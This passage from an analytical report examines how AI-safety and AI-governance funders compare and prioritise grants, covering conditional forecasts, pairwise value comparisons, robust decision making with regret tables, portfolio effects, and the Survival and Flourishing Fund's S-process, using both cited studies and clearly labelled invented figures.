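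Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. This is the same kind of finding as the 62% in the screening model. A funder who wanted to settle the disagreement would learn more from research on economic effects than from another survey on when AI will reach some level of ability.

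Some forecasts estimate the chance of an outcome that may lead to harm, rather than the chance of the harm itself. Aldred, in a report for the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives probabilities of 51% and 68% that more than ten actors will be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on hardware policies. To rank those policies, a reader still has to decide whether having fewer leading developers would make the world safer, since fewer companies would be easier to regulate but would hold more power.

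### Why a conditional probability can mislead

The probability of a harm if a government adopts a policy doesn't measure the policy's effect on that harm. Governments tend to act when they are worried, so the passage of a law is also evidence that the danger is high.

Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, the law halves the risk in both, and a frightened parliament is more likely to pass it.

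| Invented figures | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk without the law | 2% | 0.2% |
| Annual risk with the law | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |

If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the world is the dangerous one, and the risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%. If it doesn't pass, the risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%. A forecaster who answers both questions perfectly will therefore make the law look harmful, even though it lowers the average risk from 1.1% to 0.55%.

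The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If every major economy requires DNA screening, governments are probably cooperating well on other dangers too, and part of the lower risk would be due to that cooperation.

One remedy is to ask forecasters about an imposed change, for example by telling them that a court ruling unrelated to the danger will bring the law into force. Another is to hold background conditions constant. Williams and colleagues partly did this by having their experts assume a given level of AI capability before judging the safeguards. Karger and colleagues asked directly for each policy's effect. Both approaches make the question clearer, but the answer is still an opinion about cause and effect, and nobody will observe the same year with and without the law.

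### How many times as valuable is X as Y?

Many grants have no specific outcome to forecast. A funder can still ask people how many times as valuable one grant is as another. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that this is more concrete than asking for the value of either one. The resulting ratios give more information than a ranking.

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tested the method with six researchers and 15 documents, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers used an app to estimate how many times as valuable one document was as another. For each document, the app then took the geometric mean of the values implied by every chain of answers linking it to a reference document. If three chains imply that a document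 is 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, its value is ∛(60 × 20 × 25), or about 31.

The six researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One valued the best document at about 10⁵ times the worst, and another at more than 10¹² times. Individual researchers also gave answers that were inconsistent with each other. One researcher's separate comparisons implied that a document was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times.

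They spent only an hour or two each, and more time might have helped. Linch Zhang, one of the six, thought the deeper problem was that most of the value of research depends on whether a few specific events happen, such as one funder making a better decision. Without careful study, he had little intuition about that.

In his second experiment, Sempere asked six researchers to value nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Before any discussion, they used the app and a second method, which compared each grant with a reference grant in its category. The two 90% ranges a researcher gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. This is a serious failure, since at least one of the ranges must have been far too narrow or in the wrong place.

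After an hour of discussion, the researchers mostly agreed. For the grant to GovAI, their ranges all included the values from 48 to 54, on a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100. But one range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other, and another went below zero. Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, because people may agree after learning the same facts or because they feel pressure to agree.

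Negative values also made the calculation fail, because a geometric mean doesn't work when one rater thinks a grant did good and another thinks it did harm. This kind of disagreement is common in AI governance.

The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere recommends comparisons for relatively small decisions and a step-by-step model for important ones, which seems right. A grantmaker can also use the comparisons to find judgments to reconsider, such as a 400 that should have been a 33, even if neither number is reliable.

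In a larger survey comparing types of staff, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also advised on grants, asked readers with experience in AI alignment or grantmaking to value various goods. He kept 50 of 61 responses. His *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* measures value in units of one extra technical alignment researcher from a training programme such as MATS. Based on the median answers, $1 million given to a good grantmaker to allocate was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

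A typical AI journalist was worth 1.2 researchers or 1.7 typical policy people, so a typical policy person was worth about 0.7 of a researcher. A five-percentage-point improvement in American AI policy was worth 93 typical policy people or just over four extraordinary ones. On these figures, an extraordinary policy person is worth about 21 typical ones, so which people a programme would produce matters far more than whether they do technical or policy work.

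The 0.7 measures how 50 of the blog's readers valued adding one person of each type to the field. It doesn't measure what such people have achieved or include the cost of training them. One commenter complained that the typical policy person in the question was underqualified compared with the technical researcher, and the extraordinary one overqualified. Another thought the value given to American policy was far too low, because the United States can bind all the leading AI companies. Commenters also disagreed about what an improvement of five points would mean. Separating respondents by policy and technical experience barely changed the results, but nearly all the respondents came from the same community.

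The dollar value also needs care, because the survey asked about a typical graduate, while a funder deciding whether to expand the programme needs to know about an additional one. A commenter familiar with MATS put the cost of an extra place at a fifth to a quarter of $100,000, which makes the programme look like good value. Another replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the median graduate, and that other people had already paid for much of the graduate's preparation.

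### Quality weights inside a quantitative model

A measurable unit doesn't remove subjective weights if the analyst then adjusts it for quality. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared YouTube channels on AI safety by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They took their inspiration from GiveWell, which publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for charities. Their formula is:

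quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures audience quality and normally runs from 0.1 to 100. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message and runs from 0.01 to 10, with Robert Miles's videos as the standard. Qm measures how far the message agrees with the evaluator's values and runs from −1 to 1. The ranges for Qa and Qf each span a factor of a thousand, so these two scores can easily outweigh the data on views and costs.

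Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the global average wage to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes per dollar.

The creator of a channel called The Inside View disputed both the data and the weights. Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time of his TikTok videos about tenfold. His corrected figure of 4.15 million minutes, divided by their cost figure of $26,000, gives 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. They had also given these videos a combined quality weight of 0.1, while he argued for about 1. With the corrected viewing time, the result is 16 adjusted minutes per dollar using their weight and 160 using his. For his longer YouTube videos, he proposed a weight of 2.7 instead of their 0.2.

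The argument settled some points. The creator at first gave his TikTok clips a fidelity of 0.9, then halved it after a commenter objected and he noticed that a respected podcast had only 0.5. Anyone can also check the corrected viewing time. But no data could show whether his audience should be rated 2 or 3.

Abramovitch defended the high audience weight for Robert Miles by saying that he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and everyone mentioned Miles first. Three people also told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Most of the 50 came from two social settings, and he accepted that this biased the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Their answers show that Miles is well known among such people, but not that his average viewer is unusually influential.

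Some results didn't depend on the weights. Rational Animations, which spent about $4.4 million, came eighth with or without the quality adjustment. That makes its rank more trustworthy than one the weights produced, but only as a measure of viewing. Watching a video may not change anyone's career or vote, and the averages don't show what additional spending would achieve. The index acknowledges the second problem, and its spreadsheet is public so that others can change the weights.

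### When a better estimate is worth buying

A funder who finds an estimate too uncertain can pay for more evidence. The value of information is how much that evidence is expected to improve the funder's final choice. It is zero if no possible finding would change that choice.

Trials like those used in medicine can supply evidence for AI policy too. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Parry and colleagues report that 5.2% of those with access to language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their median forecaster had expected 27% with language models and 12% with only the internet.

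Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

These answers allow a rough calculation for the invented screening campaign, which averts 90 deaths on average. Suppose a new trial has a 15% chance of finding a large benefit from AI. The campaign would avert 175 deaths if the trial finds one and 75 if it doesn't. These two figures are in the same ratio as 0.7% and 0.3%, and their weighted average is 0.15 × 175 + 0.85 × 75 = 90. Without a trial, the funder should choose its other option, which would avert 100 deaths for the same $2 million.

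A perfectly reliable trial would let the funder switch to the campaign when the benefit was large. The expected result would be 0.15 × 175 + 0.85 × 100 = 111.25 deaths averted, a gain of 11.25. At $20,000 per death averted, the cost of the other option, the trial would be worth up to $225,000. A trial that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would be worth $95,000.

The trial is worth even less if a surprising result is unlikely. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate of only 7% with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026. With a 5% chance of a large benefit instead of 15%, even a perfect trial would be worth only $75,000. If the other option averted 200 deaths, the trial would be worth nothing to this funder, because that option would be better than the campaign regardless of the trial's result.

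The same reasoning applies to choosing what to study. The effect on deaths accounts for most of the uncertainty in the screening model, but the funder should pay to study it only if a plausible answer would change the grant. In a comment on Sempere's first experiment, David Reinstein suggested valuing research this way, by how much it improves later funding and policy decisions. He added that this would miss its influence on other researchers and on decision-makers whom nobody can track. One funder's $225,000 therefore underestimates what a trial is worth if governments and other foundations would also use the result.

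## Choosing without a single ranking: scenarios, portfolios and divided budgets

Cost-effectiveness models and conditional forecasts rely on probabilities that their users often don't accept. One board member may think that the leading AI powers will probably agree on limits for frontier AI, while another thinks an agreement is close to impossible, and there are too few past cases to settle the matter. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model of how actions lead to outcomes. The board can still choose by looking for a plan that does tolerably well whichever member is right, spreading its money over several plans, or giving each member a share to spend.

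### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, set out a method called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In a conventional analysis, people agree on a forecast and then look for the option that suits it best. Robust decision making starts from the options and asks what would make each one fail. Analysts work through four steps:

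1. They list the options and the futures that could affect them.
2. They compute the result of every option in every future. With a computer model there can be thousands of futures, each a different combination of assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions under which each option does badly.
4. They revise the options to deal with those conditions and run the test again.

The invented campaign for a DNA-screening law illustrates the third step. Suppose the funder counts the campaign as a failure if it costs more than $100,000 per death averted, so the $2 million grant must avert at least 20 deaths. The law has a 30% chance of passing, and companies' compliance is 70%. If full compliance would avert 5,000 deaths, the campaign succeeds even if the grant accounts for only 2% of the law's chance of passing. If full compliance would avert 500, the grant has to account for 19%. The campaign therefore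 fails when the law would avert few deaths and the grant adds little to its chance of passing. The board can identify this combination without agreeing on how likely it is.

A common way to compare results is by regret, the gap between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best option achieves in that future. The next table shows an example with the three invented governance proposals and made-up units of benefit.

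| Option | Result if states can cooperate | Result if they can't | Regret if they can | Regret if they can't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. International agreement | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B. Mandatory audits | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C. Incident reporting | 3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The audits have the smallest maximum regret, so a funder who follows this rule chooses them, even though they are not the best option in either future. If p is the chance that cooperation proves possible, the expected results are 1 + 9p for the agreement, 6 for the audits and 8 − 5p for the reporting scheme. The audits have the highest expected result only when p is between 0.40 and about 0.56.

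The rule is most useful to a divided board. Suppose one member puts the chance of cooperation at 70% and another at 20%. The first expects the most from the agreement, at 7.3 units, and the second expects the most from the reporting scheme, at 7. Both expect 6 units from the audits, which is 1.3 less than the first member's best option and 1 less than the second's. The agreement would fall 4.2 units short of the second member's best option, and the reporting scheme would fall 2.8 short of the first's.

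In the table, the agreement does badly only if states won't cooperate, so the funder could begin with audits, pay a small team to keep a draft treaty ready, and move most of the money if governments start serious talks. Suppose this plan yields 5 units if cooperation proves impossible and 9 if it proves possible, which is less than the agreement yields because the treaty work starts late. Its largest regret is then 3, and it has the highest expected result for any p between 1/3 and 0.8. The gain depends on noticing in time that cooperation has become possible, so planners choose signposts in advance, such as two governments letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

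### How far regret depends on the list

Critics object that regret depends on which options and futures the analyst happened to list. Suppose someone adds to the three proposals a more ambitious treaty that would yield 14 units if states can cooperate and nothing if they can't. The best result with cooperation is now 14, so the audits' largest regret rises to 8, the same as the new treaty's. The ordinary agreement's largest regret stays at 7, so the funder should now choose the agreement instead of the audits. An option that nobody picks has changed the choice between two others, as inferior copies did under the Borda count. Expected values don't have this fault, since adding a treaty doesn't change the expected results of the agreement or the audits.

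Adding a future can also change the ranking. If companies in the new future escape audits by moving their work abroad, and the original three proposals yield 9, 1 and 5 there, the audits' largest regret becomes 8 and they drop to last place. This happens even if the new future is very unlikely, because the rule ignores probability.

People who use the method reply that regret is a tool for finding weaknesses, and that someone still has to judge how much each weakness matters. In this example, if the two original futures are equally likely, the audits keep the highest expected result as long as the chance of evasion is below about 6%. A board that cannot agree on an exact probability might still agree that it is well above 6%, which would be enough to reject or redesign the audits.

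Analysts can also replace regret with a minimum standard and count the futures in which each option meets it. If the standard is 5 units, the audits meet it in both original futures, while the agreement and the reporting scheme each meet it in one. Adding the ambitious treaty doesn't change those counts. But somebody has to set the standard, and if it were 7 units, the audits would fail in both futures.

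The reply is convincing when analysts try many futures, publish them and let critics add more, but it is much weaker for a table this small, where adding one row or column reverses the choice.

### Which futures to test

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five problems that AI with general human-level abilities could create for national security, including a decisive new weapon, a shift in the balance of power between countries, and non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction. A government can treat each problem as a scenario and check a proposed strategy against it, but this verbal test doesn't calculate how badly a strategy fails.

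Other futures concern governance itself. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes five dimensions: central or decentralised authority, strong or minimal enforcement, adaptive or lasting rules, private leadership or shared control, and a broad or narrow range of concerns. Using only the two ends of each dimension would give 2⁵ = 32 futures. But the dimensions are not independent, so some combinations are more plausible than others. Schiff describes four that already exist in other fields: the regimes for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software.

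A charity that trains AI auditors could test its plan against these. Aviation has some of the strictest and most uniform enforcement of any industry, and if AI enforcement became similar, auditors would have work in every large market. Under minimal enforcement, few companies would hire them. The charity might then teach skills that are also useful in companies' own safety teams, so that its plan depends less on what legislators do.

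A legislature should be more careful with the same list, because it decides how strong enforcement will be. If it treated weak enforcement as a future to prepare for, it would be planning around a failure it could prevent. It would do better to test its bills against things it doesn't control, such as how fast AI develops and who builds it.

### Portfolios

A funder can also reduce regret by combining options. Splitting the money equally between the international agreement and the reporting scheme would yield 6.5 units if states can cooperate and 4.5 if they can't. The regret is 3.5 in both cases, compared with a largest regret of 4 for the audits and 7 for either of the two proposals alone. This assumes that half the money buys half the result, but a half-funded treaty campaign may well achieve nothing.

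A list of separate scores misses several things that affect the value of a combination. One is diminishing returns. Suppose each proposal asks for $3 million, and successive millions achieve the following (again invented):

| Proposal | First million | Second million | Third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. International agreement | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B. Mandatory audits | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C. Incident reporting | 6 | 2 | 1 |

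Suppose a funder has $4 million. If it ranks the proposals by the value of their first million and meets each request in full, it gives $3 million to the agreement and $1 million to the audits, for 10 + 4 + 1 + 7 = 22 units. If it instead gives each million to the best remaining use, it gives $1 million to the agreement, $2 million to the audits and $1 million to the reporting scheme, for 28 units.

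The same issue came up in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, where a commenter was surprised that respondents had rated an AI think tank at the United Nations far below an American one. The UN think tank would apparently be the first of its kind, while many American think tanks already spend much of their time on AI. A respondent who pictured a typical think tank in each place could easily have missed this difference.

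Proposals can also be complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other. An audit law might be worth 2 units without trained auditors, and training auditors might be worth 1 unit without a law, but together they might be worth 12. If a funder can afford two projects and the third candidate is a research project worth 4, a funder who scored each project separately would choose the research and the law, for a total of 6 instead of 12. Projects can also be substitutes. Two campaigns for the same bill might be worth 5 units each alone but only 6 together.

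Scoring every combination is impractical, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five proposals from 20. But there are only 190 pairs, and an expert can probably dismiss most of them quickly as unrelated. A funder could also ask each applicant which other projects theirs depends on. This should reveal many links in AI governance, where many activities are stages of one process.

Donors, like projects, can fail together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspects that the largest donors to AI safety have much of their wealth tied to AI. Suppose a think tank has three donors, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing. The chance of losing all three is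 0.1% if their reasons are independent, but 10% if all three would withdraw in a crash in AI shares and for no other reason.

Spreading grants over more projects doesn't reduce this risk, but holding reserves in assets that don't depend on AI would help. How much to hold is less obvious, because funding might be worth much less if AI companies had crashed, as another comment on Chen's question suggests.

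### Dividing a budget between worldviews

When people disagree about values, or about the basic facts that shape them, they can divide the money and let each side spend its share as it thinks best. Open Philanthropy called its version "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of values and background beliefs, such as the view that preventing extinction matters far more than anything else.

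The usual alternative to dividing the budget is to give each worldview a probability and take the expected value. Suppose a funder is 90% confident in a view on which $1 million spent on reducing present-day harms is worth 5 units, and 10% confident in another on which $1 million spent on preventing loss of control is worth 1,000. The expected values are 4.5 and 100, so all the money goes to preventing loss of control, even though the funder thinks the view that favors it is probably wrong. The calculation also assumes that a unit means the same thing in both worldviews, which may not be true. Dividing the budget avoids the need for a common unit, but the funder then has to choose the shares, and no formula settles them.

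Strictly dividing a budget can leave everyone worse off. Suppose advocates of two worldviews control $5 million each. Each side values spending on its own favourite project at 10 units per million dollars, spending on audits at 7 and spending on the other side's favourite at zero. If each side funds its own favourite, each gets 50 units. If both put everything into audits, each gets 70 from the combined $10 million. To do this, they need to talk before spending, and each has to trust the other to keep the agreement. Talking also helps when they would otherwise work against each other, for example by funding campaigns for and against the same export controls.

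The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* describes a budget divided in roughly this way. The fund organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024 it added two tracks to its main one, each with its own evaluators, for values it calls freedom and fairness. The Freedom Track is for work on avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is for work on using AI to empower the disempowered. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $10–20 million through the Main Track and $2–4 million through each of the others.

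These amounts are estimates, and the 2025 results differed greatly from them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the Fairness Track's evaluators recommended $1.8 million of grants, just under their expected range of $2–4 million, while the Freedom Track's evaluators had the same range and recommended $13.99 million. Evaluators also often supported applications from outside their own track. Of the $34.33 million recommended in total, 55% was for applications that targeted neither freedom nor fairness. A funder who wanted to guarantee a share for fairness would need a firmer rule than these estimates.

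### The S-process

The fund arrives at these sums through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator, or "recommender", states for every applicant how much good a first dollar would do and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate another dollar. Software then simulates the resulting grants, and everyone can see them, argue about them and revise their curves. Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender in four rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that, at its core, the process has people take turns giving to the opportunity they value most among those remaining.

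In this invented example, two recommenders allocate money to three applicants in steps of $100,000. The figures show how much they value each applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 6 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 3 |
| Y | 7, then 5 | 9, then 4 | 8, then 4.5 |
| Z | 0, then 0 | 8, then 3 | 4, then 1.5 |

Recommender 1 first gives $100,000 to X, and Recommender 2 gives $100,000 to Y. Y's most valuable $100,000 is now covered, so Recommender 1 would value giving Y more at only 5, and instead gives X a second $100,000, valued at 6. Recommender 2 then gives $100,000 to Z, valued at 8. After $400,000, X has $200,000, and Y and Z have $100,000 each. If they had used the averages instead, Y would have received $200,000 and X only $100,000, even though Recommender 1 values X more than anything else on the list.

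This is intentional. The fund says it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone quite likes. A committee vote tends to eliminate unusual ideas, and a funder that can tolerate many failures may not want that. In 2025 the fund also used a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of the others'. This recommender accounted for $3.58 million.

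Relying on enthusiasts makes the S-process prone to the optimizer's curse. If 12 recommenders, the number who took part in 2025, judged the same applicant with independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high on average. The risk is greater when a project could do harm. In 2025 the S-process recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. The process therefore seems better suited to long shots that might achieve nothing than to policies that half the panel thinks would make things worse.

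The fund gives no subtotal for AI governance, and it would be hard to decide which recipients to count. The next table shows six recipients that work mainly on policy, with amounts in thousands of dollars. They include the organisations behind GovAI's survey of safety practices, the survey of 105 technical research areas, SaferAI's company ratings and the Paris vote on governance priorities.

| Recipient, 2025 | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
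|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 34 | 538 | 0 | 0 | 572 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| The Future Society | 0 | 336 | 0 | 0 | 336 |
| SaferAI | 0 | 307 | 4 | 0 | 311 |

Together they account for $4.0 million, or 12% of the round. Most of them got nearly all their money from a single track. A panel that had to agree on one ranking might have turned some of them down. GovAI received nothing from the Main Track, and more than half of its total came from the simulated average.

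The last column does not rank applicants by merit. Of GovAI's $756,000, $696,000 was a matching pledge of 25 cents for every dollar from other donors, so GovAI had to raise about $2.8 million to claim it all. Applicants who accepted such pledges also got a boost in the calculation. Large organisations can use more money than small ones, so a small grant may mean only that the applicant needed little.

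The totals are also a poor guide for the next donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recomputes the grants with larger budgets. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, had the largest recommendation in the original round, at $2,035,000. With another $5 million to distribute, it would get $20,000 more and GovAI would get $110,000 more. With another $15 million, it would get $220,000 more and GovAI $290,000 more. The best use of money changes as the budget grows, which a ranking can't show because its order is the same for every budget.

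This approach depends on how good the curves are. Mowshowitz reports that recommenders in the 2026 round had more than 200 applications to consider, even after a preliminary filter, and that the fund expects them to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if divided equally. He spent longer than the fund expected, sometimes several times as long in past rounds, and still felt short of time. He also says it is difficult to make a single figure, the value of the next dollar, reflect many conflicting considerations. Recommenders still have to weigh importance against tractability, and they do so in their heads, so nobody can inspect the weights.

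Recommenders also have some incentive to misstate their curves. If both recommenders in the example like Y, each would prefer that the other pay for it. Mowshowitz thinks that people can game the system a little but that others would notice. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a new platform that extends the S-process to many donors. When two donors want to fund the same project, the platform deals with this problem by splitting the cost between them in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. A donor giving $3 million and another giving $1 million would pay $150,000 and $50,000 towards a $200,000 grant.

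Evaluators on the platform don't have to consider every application, which should give them more time for the subjects they know. But this may mean that only one evaluator reads an unusual proposal closely. Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors allocate through them, which pays for careful work but also gives them a reason to recommend what wealthy donors already like.

### Agreeing on a list without an order

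Some groups stop before the point where they would have to rank anything or divide any money. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* is a recent example. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups. It drew up the list with a committee of 20 people, including staff of Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft as well as the Center for Democracy & Technology, the OECD and the BBC. The priorities are:

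- infrastructure for governing AI agents, with security and privacy safeguards
- better documentation and public reporting
- international coordination through shared baselines
- protection of the human voice and of people's ability to tell what is genuine
- public understanding of AI and a workforce able to adapt to it
- clearer goals for national "AI sovereignty"

Partnership on AI numbers them from 1 to 6 but doesn't say whether the order means anything.

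A list like this can win agreement because its supporters don't need the same reasons or weights. A company may want standard documentation because it lowers the cost of selling in several countries, and a campaign group may want it because it exposes bad practice. If they had to decide whether documentation mattered more than jobs, they might never agree. Officials can also use the list to see which subjects a varied group thinks deserve their attention, and it includes 31 suggested actions on those subjects.

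The list gives little help to a ministry that has staff for only two of the six priorities, apart from a remark that existing momentum makes documentation easier to tackle in 2026. It contains no budgets or estimates of effect. Some of its wording also hides disagreements that would return as soon as someone drafted a law. For example, the entry on agents calls for a deeper understanding of liability, which both supporters and opponents of strict liability could accept.

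The need for agreement may also keep contested options off the list. The 44 organisations that voted after the Paris summit put legally binding "red lines" first, but Partnership on AI's six priorities don't include them. The two groups had different members and answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that anyone blocked the idea. But a proposal that one large company strongly opposes is more likely to survive a vote, or a process that rewards strong support from one person, than a search for wording that 20 people can all support.

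Some of the 31 actions are specific enough to check later, like setting up a way for governments to recognise one another's AI audits or building a public, validated repository of evaluations. Others, such as weighing the geopolitical pros and cons of partnerships, describe work that a government could claim to have done in any year.
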